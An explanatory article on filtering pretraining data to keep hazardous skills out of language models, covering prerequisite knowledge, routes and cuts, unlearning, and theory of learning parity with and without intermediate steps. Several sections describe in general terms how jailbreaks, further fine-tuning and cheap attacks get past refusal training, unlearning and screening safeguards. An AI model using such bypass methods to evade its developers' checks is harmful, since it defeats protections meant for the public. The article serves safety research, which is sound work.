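# Identifying the prerequisite knowledge behind hazardous AI capabilities

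## How could withholding training data keep a dangerous skill out of a model?

Data filtering means removing selected text from an AI model's training data. Developers have long filtered out low-quality, duplicate and abusive text. More recently, some researchers have asked whether filtering can also leave a language model without one dangerous skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, while it stays good at nearly everything else. This skill is called the target capability. To keep it out, a developer has to decide which text to remove, and instructions for the act itself are probably the smallest part of that text. To use such instructions, a person first needs other knowledge, most of it technical and ordinary-looking, and somebody has to work out which pieces of it matter.

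### How a model picks up its abilities

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one). Developers set the weights mainly through pretraining, in which the model goes through a vast collection of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other documents, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training text contained more than 10 trillion tokens, some of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A model learns subjects such as medicine and French as a by-product of this process, because knowing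 some medicine, for example, improves its predictions of medical text.

Pretraining reduces a model's loss. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If a document reads "the doctor prescribed insulin" and the model gave "insulin" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A model trained on little medical text might have given "insulin" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.61. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Researchers can average the loss over many medical papers to get a quick estimate of how much medicine a model has absorbed. This works even on small models that would fail a medical exam whether or not their training data was filtered. But the loss gives only an estimate, and a filter can affect it very directly, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level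 data filtering*, also gave their largest models exam questions and everyday health queries.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection of data. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights for download, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune it.

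### Why not remove the skill afterwards?

Developers usually let a model learn whatever is in its training data, then train it to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training changes how the model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that persist underneath. Users can bypass the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat them, or remove the refusals with further fine-tuning.

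Unlearning is a more ambitious approach. One common method adjusts the weights until the model's internal activity on forbidden text looks like noise, while keeping its activity on other text roughly constant. This suppresses the forbidden answers, but only temporarily. O'Brien and colleagues applied a related technique, circuit breaking, to a model that had learned some hazard-related biology, then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. The safeguard failed even though they had not tried to reteach the biology. General encyclopedia text could hardly have taught the model the missing answers, so the most likely explanation is that circuit breaking had blocked access to the knowledge without erasing it. Rathi and Radford found something similar when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on medical papers. Its loss on medical text dropped steeply almost at once, while the loss of filtered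 models fell gradually. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) likewise say in *DETER* that an attacker can rapidly undo unlearning done after pretraining.

A company that keeps its weights private has further options, such as separate programs that screen each question and answer. Rathi and Radford point out that jailbreaks have also bypassed those screens, some with few resources. An open-weight model has no such screen because the user runs it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

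### Withholding the stepping stones

Developers can instead withhold the relevant data before training begins. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter article on the same experiments by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led them, starts from the intuition that a jailbroken model is of little use to an attacker if it never learned the subject. Complex skills build on simpler knowledge, so a model that never trains on that knowledge may never acquire the skill. An attacker then has to teach it the subject, which takes far more text and computing than unlocking a skill it already has.

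Withholding training data might fail in two ways. A model might reach the skill by another route, without the withheld prerequisites. An attacker might also paste the missing knowledge into the prompt, which O'Brien and colleagues found worked quite well on their filtered models. Still, the same models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the withheld subject, which is some evidence for the approach.

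Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot explain how to cast a church bell, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. The developer must decide which of three kinds of knowledge to withhold. The first is explicit instructions, such as founders' manuals that give the proportions of copper and tin, the construction of the mould and the order of work. The second is the specialised knowledge behind those instructions, such as how bronze shrinks as it cools, how a mould lets gas escape and how the thickness of a bell's wall affects its notes. The third is general science, such as the fact that metals melt and that struck objects vibrate.

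The manuals are comparatively easy to filter out, because they are few, can be identified by their titles, and are needed by hardly anyone else. But removing them alone might achieve little, since a capable model that understood moulds, alloys and acoustics could perhaps work out a passable procedure for itself. General science is also easy to recognise, but no developer would remove it, because the model would become useless for almost everything. If filtering works at all, it has to work by removing the specialised knowledge, which is by far the hardest of the three to list.

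This knowledge is hard to withhold partly because it is dual-use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful ends. Similarly, sculptors and makers of ships' propellers both need to know how bronze shrinks. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that in the domains that worry developers, hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so searching for suspicious words will not separate them. Rathi and Radford note that "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security, and only the surrounding text shows which.

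The knowledge is also scattered across many documents. A remark about gas in moulds might turn up in a sculptor's memoir, a museum catalogue or an accident report. An example from 2019 suggests that a model can learn from such scraps. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of French, often in a quoted phrase. Rathi and Radford take this as a reason to filter individual tokens, since a developer who can only remove whole documents must delete a great deal of English to get rid of a little French.

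Another difficulty is that we don't know which training data contributes to a skill. An experienced metal caster could list what an apprentice should study, but a language model may not need the same things. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this gap in their own method. Their classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, looks for tokens that carry medical knowledge. They would prefer to remove whatever text makes the model better at medicine, some of which contains no medical knowledge.

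Listing the material to withhold is far easier when it is already labelled. Some AI models train on biological sequences instead of prose, and databases of genomes and proteins, unlike web pages, record which organism each entry came from. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, which trains on genomes, left out the viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

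### How researchers judge a filter

A filter can miss relevant documents or flag harmless ones. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the filter flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents relate to bell-founding, and that a filter flags 160 documents, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 50 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent. It leaves 20 relevant documents in the training data and removes 80 harmless ones. If the developer makes the filter stricter, it might flag 400 documents, including 95 of the 100 relevant ones. Recall would then rise to 95 per cent, but precision would fall to about 24 per cent.

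A developer ultimately cares about the model, where the relevant measure is collateral loss, the drop in harmless ability that filtering causes. "Loss" has its everyday meaning here, although a researcher may measure it through the model's prediction loss on harmless text. The filter's precision does not directly determine collateral loss. Deleting 80 harmless documents has no noticeable effect if the web holds thousands like them, but it does considerable damage if they were the only decent account of bronze sculpture.

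Tests for collateral damage are most informative in subjects close to the one removed. A filter aimed at hazardous biology is unlikely to hurt a model's grasp of law, so a good score on law questions is weak evidence that the filter spared other knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested their models on high-school and college biology, as well as on general knowledge and common sense. Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine, tracked the loss on biology papers for the same reason.

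Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy domain, a harmless subject that researchers study in place of a dangerous one. They chose it partly because they could not afford to train models large enough to show any real dangerous capability, whereas a fairly small model can learn measurable amounts of medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also use medicine. O'Brien and colleagues chose a subject closer to real dangerous knowledge, using a public set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio. It covers what EleutherAI describes as prerequisite knowledge for biological risk, and its designers meant it to be harmless in itself. Using a proxy also lets researchers publish their data and results fairly openly, so that others can check them.

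Applying the results of the medical experiments to hazardous skills requires an extra inference. Medicine is an enormous subject with a distinctive vocabulary, and the web is full of it. A narrow hazardous skill may rest on a few hundred obscure papers, or on knowledge that looks like routine chemistry. A filter that works on medicine might do better or worse on such a skill, and we can't tell which from the medical experiments.

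### Which developers say they filter

Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed developers' public statements in 2025 and found several mentions of filtering for harmful content, but found that no developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how anyone had checked the result.

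OpenAI made the most specific of those statements. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes the company's documentation for an open-weight model, in which OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular. It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from its earlier model GPT-4o. Anthropic has described experiments on the same four fields, in which it scanned a pretraining collection with a small classifier and then trained pairs of models to measure the effect. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims.

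Documentation from September 2026 gives little detail about whether developers filter hazardous scientific material out of training data. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it gives is to reduce personal information. The corresponding passage for the earlier GPT-5.6 was more detailed and mentioned safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive content, with sexual material involving minors as the example. The public summary for Astra describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety" and names no hazardous scientific subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's training data filtering methods. Whatever those methods removed, Anthropic judged that the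 model could still give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company relies on safeguards around the model to block such requests, and relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

Smaller developers vary in what they filter and how much they disclose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. The Chinese company Moonshot has been unusually forthcoming about results. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and compared the model with a version trained without the removal (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On a test of exploiting real software flaws, the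 unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3 per cent. The filtering therefore removed only a small part of the improvement over Kimi K3. This may be because Moonshot also wanted the model to excel at programming, and a model that can read, write and debug software already has much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

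## When is a piece of knowledge really a prerequisite?

A list of everything bell-founders know would be much too long to serve as a list of the prerequisites of bell-founding, because founders know many things they could do without. Of the knowledge they do need, some matters while they learn the craft and some while they practise it. A developer choosing what to withhold has to tell these kinds of knowledge apart, and also account for the different methods founders can use to reach the same result.

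### Learning a skill, performing it, and getting there faster

In a recorded lecture on planning lessons, the educational psychologist Robert Gagne says teachers should ask which simpler skills a pupil cannot learn a new skill without. A child learning to add two-digit numbers, for example, must already be able to add single digits and to carry. Asking the same question about those simpler skills, and then about theirs, produces a diagram that Gagne calls a learning hierarchy. The negative wording keeps the list short, since a teacher who asked what would *help* a child learn addition could list many more things.

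In arithmetic, a child goes on using the simpler skills after learning the harder one. Somebody who forgot how to carry could no longer add two-digit numbers. But learning a skill and performing it can also require different knowledge. If the only good manuals on bell-founding were in German, an apprentice without a teacher would need German to learn the craft, but could forget it afterwards. Conversely, a founder needs the proportion of tin in the bronze on the day of casting, but can learn the rest of the craft without it and read the figure off a card on the workshop wall.

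This affects what withholding can achieve. Removing German from a model that had already learned bell-founding would accomplish nothing, so German has to be withheld before the model learns bell-founding. Withholding the figure for tin accomplishes little at any time, because the user can look it up and paste it into the prompt, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with the biology that their filtered models lacked. But their test consisted of biology questions, and a passage containing the answer supplies most of what a model needs for such questions. It is less clear that a passage could replace knowledge that takes many examples to absorb, such as how to tell from a cracked bell what went wrong in the mould.

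Gagne limits learning hierarchies to rules and concepts and leaves out plain information, such as the events of the 1932 presidential election. Such facts rarely build on one another and are usually easy to look up. A list of prerequisites made up mainly of facts may therefore give less protection than its length suggests.

Some knowledge helps a model learn a skill without being necessary for it. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) counts one skill as a prerequisite of another if training on a mixture of the two teaches the second with no more data than training on the second alone. By this definition, working out the tens digit of a sum is a prerequisite for working out the ones digit. A model trained on both learned the ones digit in 32 per cent fewer steps than a model trained on the ones digit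 alone, even though finding the ones digit doesn't require the tens digit. The definition suits a developer who wants to train a model efficiently, but not one who wants to keep a model from learning a skill, because withholding knowledge that is merely helpful only delays the learning.

In practice, it is often hard to tell whether earlier knowledge is necessary or only helpful. *CurLL* (2025), a framework for testing how language models learn a sequence of skills, includes a 1-to-5 scale for rating the link between two skills. Only a 5 marks the earlier skill as essential, while a 3 means it "often occurs first, but not strictly necessary". Such ratings also reflect how people learn. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models mostly learned composite tasks after their components, but they stress that they designed these dependencies themselves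 and that the dependencies in a model's own learning may differ.

### Routes and cuts

Whether a bell founder needs a piece of knowledge also depends on the method. A founder who builds the mould around a wax bell has to know how to melt the wax out, while one who shapes the mould from loam with a wooden template does not. Knowing about wax is therefore not a prerequisite for casting bells in general. It makes sense to call something a prerequisite only for a stated method, and to keep track of the alternatives.

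A route is any set of items that together suffice for the target capability. If there are *m* routes, R₁ to Rₘ, and K is the set of items a model has, then the model has the target capability exactly when K contains every item of at least one route (Rᵢ ⊆ K for some *i*). An item is strictly necessary only if it lies in every route. A filter that removes a set of items X succeeds only if X contains at least one item from each route (X ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*), and such a set is called a cut. A strictly necessary item is a cut by itself, but a cut can also consist entirely of items that are not strictly necessary, and those cuts are easy to overlook.

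Psychologists worked out much of this decades ago to test students. In knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, a student's knowledge is the set of problem types the student has mastered, and a problem type may have several alternative sets of prerequisites. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) gives an example with ten types of algebra problem. Students who can write the equation of a line from its slope and a point on it have always mastered five other types, which include adding integers and plotting a point. They have also mastered at least two of these three: graphing a line from its equation, multiplying two binomials, and simplifying quotients with exponents. There are therefore three routes. Removing any one of the first five types would be a cut, and so would removing any two of the last three, although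 none of those three is strictly necessary.

To discover such structures, researchers ask experienced teachers whether a student who has just failed every problem in some set A is practically certain to fail problem *q* too. A yes means that A contains something from every route to *q*, so A is a cut. Ten problem types give 5,110 such questions. A few hundred types give far too many to ask, even though many answers follow from earlier ones.

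Doignon and Falmagne report that teachers answer well when A contains one problem and less reliably when it contains several. But questions about single problems can reveal only the strictly necessary items. In the algebra example, they would reveal the five universal ones and miss the rest. The builders of ALEKS, an online tutoring system that uses the theory, used students' test records to answer the questions about pairs. This eliminated 99 per cent of the combinations of knowledge that the single-problem questions had wrongly allowed. An expert who asks of each hazardous topic on a list "could anyone manage without this?" is also asking single-problem questions, and may keep answering yes without noticing that nobody could manage without two of the topics at once.

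The prerequisites this theory identifies for students may not apply to language models. Multiplying binomials, for example, is listed as a prerequisite for writing the equation of a line, but it plays no obvious part in that task. It may be listed only because schools teach it earlier, and language models don't learn algebra in the order schools teach it. The records show what students who fail a task also tend not to know, which is weaker evidence than withholding that knowledge and testing whether they fail.

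Some theories of language models don't allow for alternative prerequisites. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) assume that a model acquires an advanced skill only after acquiring all of its prerequisite skills on the level below. If dangerous skills worked like that, filtering would be much easier, because a developer could block a skill by removing the one prerequisite whose loss would do the least harm.

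### Six items and one mistake

Suppose an invented skill has three routes, {a, b, c}, {a, d} and {b, e, f}. Removing an item loses some harmless ability: 10 units for a, 8 for b, 1 for c, 2 for d, 1 for e and 3 for f. The losses for a and b are large because these are broad subjects with many harmless uses, while the other four are specialised. Assume that the loss from removing several items is the sum of their separate losses.

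No item appears in all three routes, so none is strictly necessary. Removing all six would break every route, at a total cost of 25, but smaller cuts also work. Breaking {a, d} requires removing a or d. Removing a also breaks {a, b, c}, and the lowest total for breaking the remaining route as well is 11, by removing e. Removing d leaves two routes open. The developer could break both by removing b, for a total of 10, or break them separately by removing c and e, for a total of 4. The cut with the lowest total is therefore {c, d, e}, which lets the model keep both broad subjects.

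Now suppose c was never necessary, so the first route is just {a, b}. A model without c, d and e still has the skill, because it has a and b. The cut with the lowest total weight is now {b, d}, at 10. The table lists every cut that would need all of its items if c were necessary, as originally believed.

| Items removed | Cost | Works if the first route is {a, b, c} | Works if it is {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|
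| c, d, e | 4 | yes | no |
| c, d, f | 6 | yes | no |
| b, d | 10 | yes | yes |
| a, e | 11 | yes | yes |
| a, f | 13 | yes | yes |
| a, b | 18 | yes | yes |

The developer was wrong about only one item, c, which had one of the two lowest removal costs. Correcting the mistake more than doubles the total cost and means giving up b, a broad subject that had looked safe. This happens because c was the only specialised item in the first route. Without c, that route runs entirely through general knowledge, so any cut must remove some of it.

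There are several ways to be wrong about c. It might be helpful but not necessary, the model might be able to work it out from a and b, or the skill might require it only at the moment of use, when a user can put it in the prompt. In each case, the route shrinks to {a, b}, so it matters which kind of prerequisite an item is.

The opposite mistake is less dangerous. If the developer believes that the first route is {a, b} when it is really {a, b, c}, the cut {b, d} still works, but the developer gives up 10 units when 4 would have been enough. Wrongly adding an item to a route can make a useless cut look sound, while wrongly leaving one out can only make the developer give up more than necessary. Including doubtful prerequisites to be safe works for a developer who removes everything on the list. A developer who removes only a cut should count an item as part of a route only if there is good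 evidence that the route fails without it. A developer unsure about c could still remove b and d, giving up the extra 6 units as insurance.

### Finding a cut in practice

Six items give only 64 possible sets, few enough to check by hand. Each extra item doubles the number, and with 300 items there are more sets than atoms in the observable universe. Finding the smallest set that includes at least one item from every route is an instance of the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

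NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving everything in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

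Quick methods can find a fairly low-cost cut. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2022) describes a greedy method that repeatedly removes the item that breaks the most remaining routes per unit of cost. On the original example, this finds {c, d, e}. Once the first route shrinks to {a, b}, it removes e, then d, then b, for a total cost of 11. A cost of 10 would be enough, because removing b makes removing e unnecessary. According to *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, a quick method can guarantee a cost of at most 1 + ln *m* times the minimum when there are *m* routes, or about eight times for a thousand routes. *Hitting the Romans* (2023) cites a proof that no quick method can guarantee much better unless every problem in NP has a quick solution.

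These are worst cases, and software can often find the exact answer for problems with hundreds of items. An incomplete list of routes is probably a bigger problem than the computation, because no method can cut a route that is missing from the list.

Researchers have run into both difficulties while trying to erase facts from trained models, a different task from filtering but one with the same structure. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) invented 100 people with 400 family relationships, along with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They count a fact as erased only if nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. For more than half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would achieve this, and erasing one fact could mean removing more than ten. None of the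 four unlearning methods they tried could, on average, remove 80 per cent of such a set while leaving 80 per cent of the other facts intact.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested ways to remove facts that a model can infer from other facts. They used facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which a model can infer from their having the same father. For each of 100 such facts, they searched a model's knowledge for chains of other facts that led to it. They then compared removing the fact alone, removing it with everything in the chains, and removing it with only a cut, which is a set of facts that includes at least one from every chain. They looked for the cut whose facts had the lowest total confidence from the model. This was far easier to compute than in the general problem because each chain was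 a series of links between two characters.

With one of the five unlearning methods, on the model Qwen3.5-27B, removing the fact alone scored 0.56 on a scale where 1 means that every supporting chain is broken. Removing everything scored 0.95, but the model then gave its original answer to only 61 per cent of questions about neighbouring facts. The cut scored 0.88 and preserved 89 per cent of those answers. On a second model, Gemma4-31B-Base, the cut scored only 0.58, compared with 0.39 for removing the fact alone and almost exactly 1 for removing everything.

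In theory, a cut should work as well as removing everything. It probably fell short partly because the search missed some chains. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a reference map of the novels contained 2,794 that the model could have used. On Qwen, where the cut worked better, the figures were much closer, at 2,618 and 3,197. Many chains were also hard to find by asking the model. Wang and colleagues found 828 of the 1,376 from Gemma's written answers alone, and the others by examining its internal activity for related characters it had not mentioned.

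### What the picture of routes and cuts leaves out

The discussion so far has assumed that each item of knowledge is either present or absent, but real filters miss some documents. If a filter catches 95 per cent of the documents on gas in moulds, the model may still learn half of the subject from the other 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues allow for partial knowledge by treating a chain as only as strong as the fact the model is least sure of. That seems reasonable for a chain of deductions, but it is less convincing for a craft, where someone very good at one part of the job can often make up for weakness in another.

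Skills also come in degrees. A rough idea of acoustics may be enough to cast a bell that rings, while casting a set of bells in tune with one another takes much more. *A note on knowledge structures delineated by fuzzy skill multimaps* (2021) extends knowledge space theory so that each route to solving a problem specifies how proficient a person must be in each skill. A filter's target capability is therefore a range of capabilities with different routes, and a filter that prevents someone from casting a tuned set may still leave them able to cast a single bell.

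The losses of useful knowledge from removing c and d don't simply add up. If the same articles cover both, removing one already causes much of the loss from removing the other. If c and d are the only two ways of learning some useful third thing, removing both causes a greater loss than the two separate losses combined. The removal that a developer expects to sacrifice the least useful knowledge may therefore turn out, once the model is trained, to sacrifice more than another would have.

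Finally, a model may be able to infer an item that the filter removed. The notation can represent this with a separate route for each way of inferring the item, replacing the item with the knowledge it follows from. But the list of routes then grows very quickly, and the new routes tend to depend on general knowledge, which has the greatest downsides to remove.

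## Does a model need the intermediate steps in order to learn a complex skill?

A developer who withholds prerequisite knowledge may still fail to filter out some examples of the finished skill, and an attacker can add such examples later by fine-tuning. The model might then learn the skill from the examples alone, without the simpler knowledge that normally comes first, just as an apprentice who knew nothing about how bronze shrinks might eventually learn to cast a good bell by casting hundreds of bad ones. Whether a model can do this depends on how training works.

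Gradient descent is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights after each batch. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and how steeply. Together these numbers form the gradient, which the algorithm uses to shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. This works well if getting part of a task right already lowers the loss a little, but if only the complete solution lowers it, the gradient gives almost no indication of how to change the weights.

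### A puzzle without partial credit

Computer scientists study this situation with a puzzle called sparse parity. Each example is a row of *n* random bits (zeros and ones), labeled by whether the number of ones in *k* secret positions is odd or even. The learner has to predict the label for new rows. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 6, there are 15,890,700 possible sets of secret positions.

A learner that has found five of the six positions still predicts correctly only half the time, no better than one that has found none, because the sixth bit is as likely to be one as zero and flips the answer whenever it is one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that accuracy therefore gives no feedback until the guess is exactly right.

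Suppose each row also comes with partial answers: the first secret bit, the parity of the first two, the parity of the first three, and so on. The learner can then find the first position by testing at most 50 candidates, the second by testing at most 49, and so on down to 45 for the sixth. Learning the same final skill now takes at most 285 tests instead of nearly 16 million.

A few dozen labelled rows are enough in principle to solve the puzzle, because each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. If the labels contain no errors, a computer can find the right set quickly with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. But the puzzle is hard for methods that learn from average tendencies in the data, as gradient descent does.

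### Learning it anyway, at a price

Neural networks can nevertheless learn sparse parity from the final labels alone. Barak and colleagues tested fifteen network designs on rows of 10, 20 and 30 bits (*n*) with two to four secret positions (*k*). Every combination of design, *n* and *k* succeeded within 100,000 training steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts, using at least one of four learning rates. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*. In most designs, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose quickly to 100.

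Training was making progress throughout, although the accuracy did not show it. A random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. The gradient is slightly different at the secret positions than elsewhere, and training can use that difference. In a simple case that Barak and colleagues worked out, the difference shrinks as *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2). For *n* = 50 bits and *k* = 6 secret positions, that is about one part in 18,000. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, which here gives 50⁵, or about 312 million, ignoring constant factors.

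Two of their theorems confirm that networks can learn the puzzle, under restrictive conditions:

- A two-layer network succeeds if it has on the order of 2^*k* · *k* units or more, starts from a particular pattern of weights, and sees batches of around *n*^*k* examples. The proof also requires *k* to be even and *n* to be odd and much larger than *k*⁴.
- An idealised network that multiplies *k* simple functions together succeeds with batches of any size, in about (*n*/*k*)^(2*k*−1) steps. But its design assumes that the row divides into *k* known blocks with one secret position in each.

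They also proved that, for a continuous-time version of the idealised network with *k* at least 3, nearly all of the training time passes before the error falls below 49 per cent.

### Staircases and missing steps

If we write the bits as +1 and −1 instead of one and zero, the parity of several bits is their product. In the puzzle with three secret bits, the network then has to learn *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares this with a "staircase", *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃. A network can detect the first term at once, because it depends on a single bit. Once the network uses *z*₁, it again needs to search for only one bit to find *z*₂, and then one more to find *z*₃.

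A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The terms need not be nested. For example, *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + *z*₄ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄ has the property because its last term adds no new bits. Abbe and colleagues proved that the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for learning from a number of examples proportional to the length of the row, *d*. The exceptions to sufficiency are particular choices of the terms' coefficients, which would have probability zero if the coefficients were picked at random. The result holds for random bits, a fixed number of relevant positions, and very wide two-layer networks that train on fresh examples in a particular mathematical limit.

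A function without the property is harder to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimate how much harder using a quantity they call the leap. The leap *L* is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that training takes about *d*^(*L*−1) steps, or about *d* steps if *L* is 1. The table applies this formula to six secret bits in a row of 50, when the function contains only some of the six staircase terms. These estimates ignore constant and logarithmic factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

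| Terms present (by number of bits) | Leap | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 50 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 50 |
| 3, 6 | 3 | 2,500 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 6 | 312,500,000 |

Removing three of the six terms has little effect if they alternate with the ones that stay, but it multiplies the training needed by 2,500 if they are the first three. Adding a single halfway term reduces the training needed from hundreds of millions to thousands. If real skills behaved like this, a filter that removed scattered intermediate material would achieve very little, even if it removed a lot. To be effective, it would have to remove a whole series of consecutive steps.

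The general formula remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for a two-layer network learning certain functions with nested terms, where the inputs are drawn from a bell curve instead of being bits. The network trains one layer at a time, and a further rule keeps its weights from growing too large. They also used ordinary training to teach a network a function that depends on 14 of 100 input bits, with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the terms in that order, with a long plateau before each of the larger ones, and the plateau lengths roughly matched the formula.

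### Training on worked answers

A staircase mixes the partial answers into a single label. Text can instead give them one after another, like a worked solution in a textbook. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) studied a parity puzzle in which half the positions are secret. After each row, they wrote the parities of pairs of secret bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the final answer. During training, the model predicted each step given the correct earlier steps.

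A simple recurrent network, which reads its input one bit at a time, can provably learn the parity puzzle when it is trained on the intermediate steps. The number of updates it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, provided the network is wide enough and each step depends on only a few earlier ones. Without the intermediate steps, the number of updates grows exponentially, but this result applies only to gradient descent on the full data. For stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches, researchers have found elaborate starting weights that make parity learnable.

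Wies and colleagues then extended the positive result to every task that a computer can perform in polynomial time, provided the training data show enough of the steps. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, some of these tasks are impossible for any polynomial-time method to learn from questions and final answers alone. Worked solutions can therefore make it practical to learn skills that would otherwise be impractical to learn. The experiment used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that was the size of the early language model BERT. It easily learned the 32-bit puzzle with the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after two million training steps.

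Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved an even sharper contrast for a one-layer transformer. When it is given the correct earlier steps, it can learn any secret set in one very large gradient update, with high probability. The proof requires somewhat more than *d*² examples and assumes the number of secret bits is a power of two. The network also starts with a lot of help, because a fixed component already computes the parity of two bits and training only has to find which two to combine at each step.

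If the model has to work from its own earlier steps, the number of updates rises to log₂ *k* for *k* secret bits, or five for 32. Training still corrects every intermediate step, and a built-in check blanks out later steps until the earlier ones are reliable. On 64-bit rows with 32 secret positions, a model without this check improved on the intermediate steps but never did better than chance on the final answer, because an error in any step ruins the result. A model trained on final answers alone made no progress.

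Kim and Suzuki also proved limits on learning without the steps when the number of secret bits is proportional to *d*. These results assume that each gradient contains small, worst-case errors. With exponentially many examples, no polynomial number of updates is enough. For more realistic amounts of data, they could prove only a much smaller gap between learning with and without the steps.

### Smaller savings in language models

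Language models learn from text that is far less regular than rows of random bits, and intermediate material has usually helped them only modestly. Chen and colleagues count a skill as a prerequisite even if it only reduces the data needed to learn another skill. They call a set of skills ordered if some, but not all, of the possible prerequisite links exist. In one test, a model had to work out the value of a variable from a chain of statements such as "b = not y". A model with 125 million weights learned to find the third variable in the chain in 35.9 per cent fewer training steps if its training data also covered the first and second. They found a similar saving, 32 per cent, for the digits of a sum.

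Similar effects appeared in Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks. Training on a mixture of writing and answering questions in both Spanish and English gave a 4.1 per cent lower loss on Spanish question writing than the same amount of training on that task alone, even though the mixture contained only a quarter as much Spanish question-writing data. Adding a text-matching task lowered the loss on detecting an author's stance by 11 per cent.

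The number of links found depends heavily on how the data is divided. Natural Instructions, divided by task category, had 42.7 per cent of the possible links. Alpaca, a set of instructions divided by type, had 97.4 per cent, and the Pile of Law, a collection of legal texts divided by source, had only 3.9 per cent. Dividing legal texts by source may hide the dependencies between legal concepts, because court rulings and statutes can each contain both elementary and advanced law. The low figure is therefore not good evidence that legal knowledge has almost no prerequisites. A developer who sorted hazardous material by journal or website could miss its prerequisites for the same reason.

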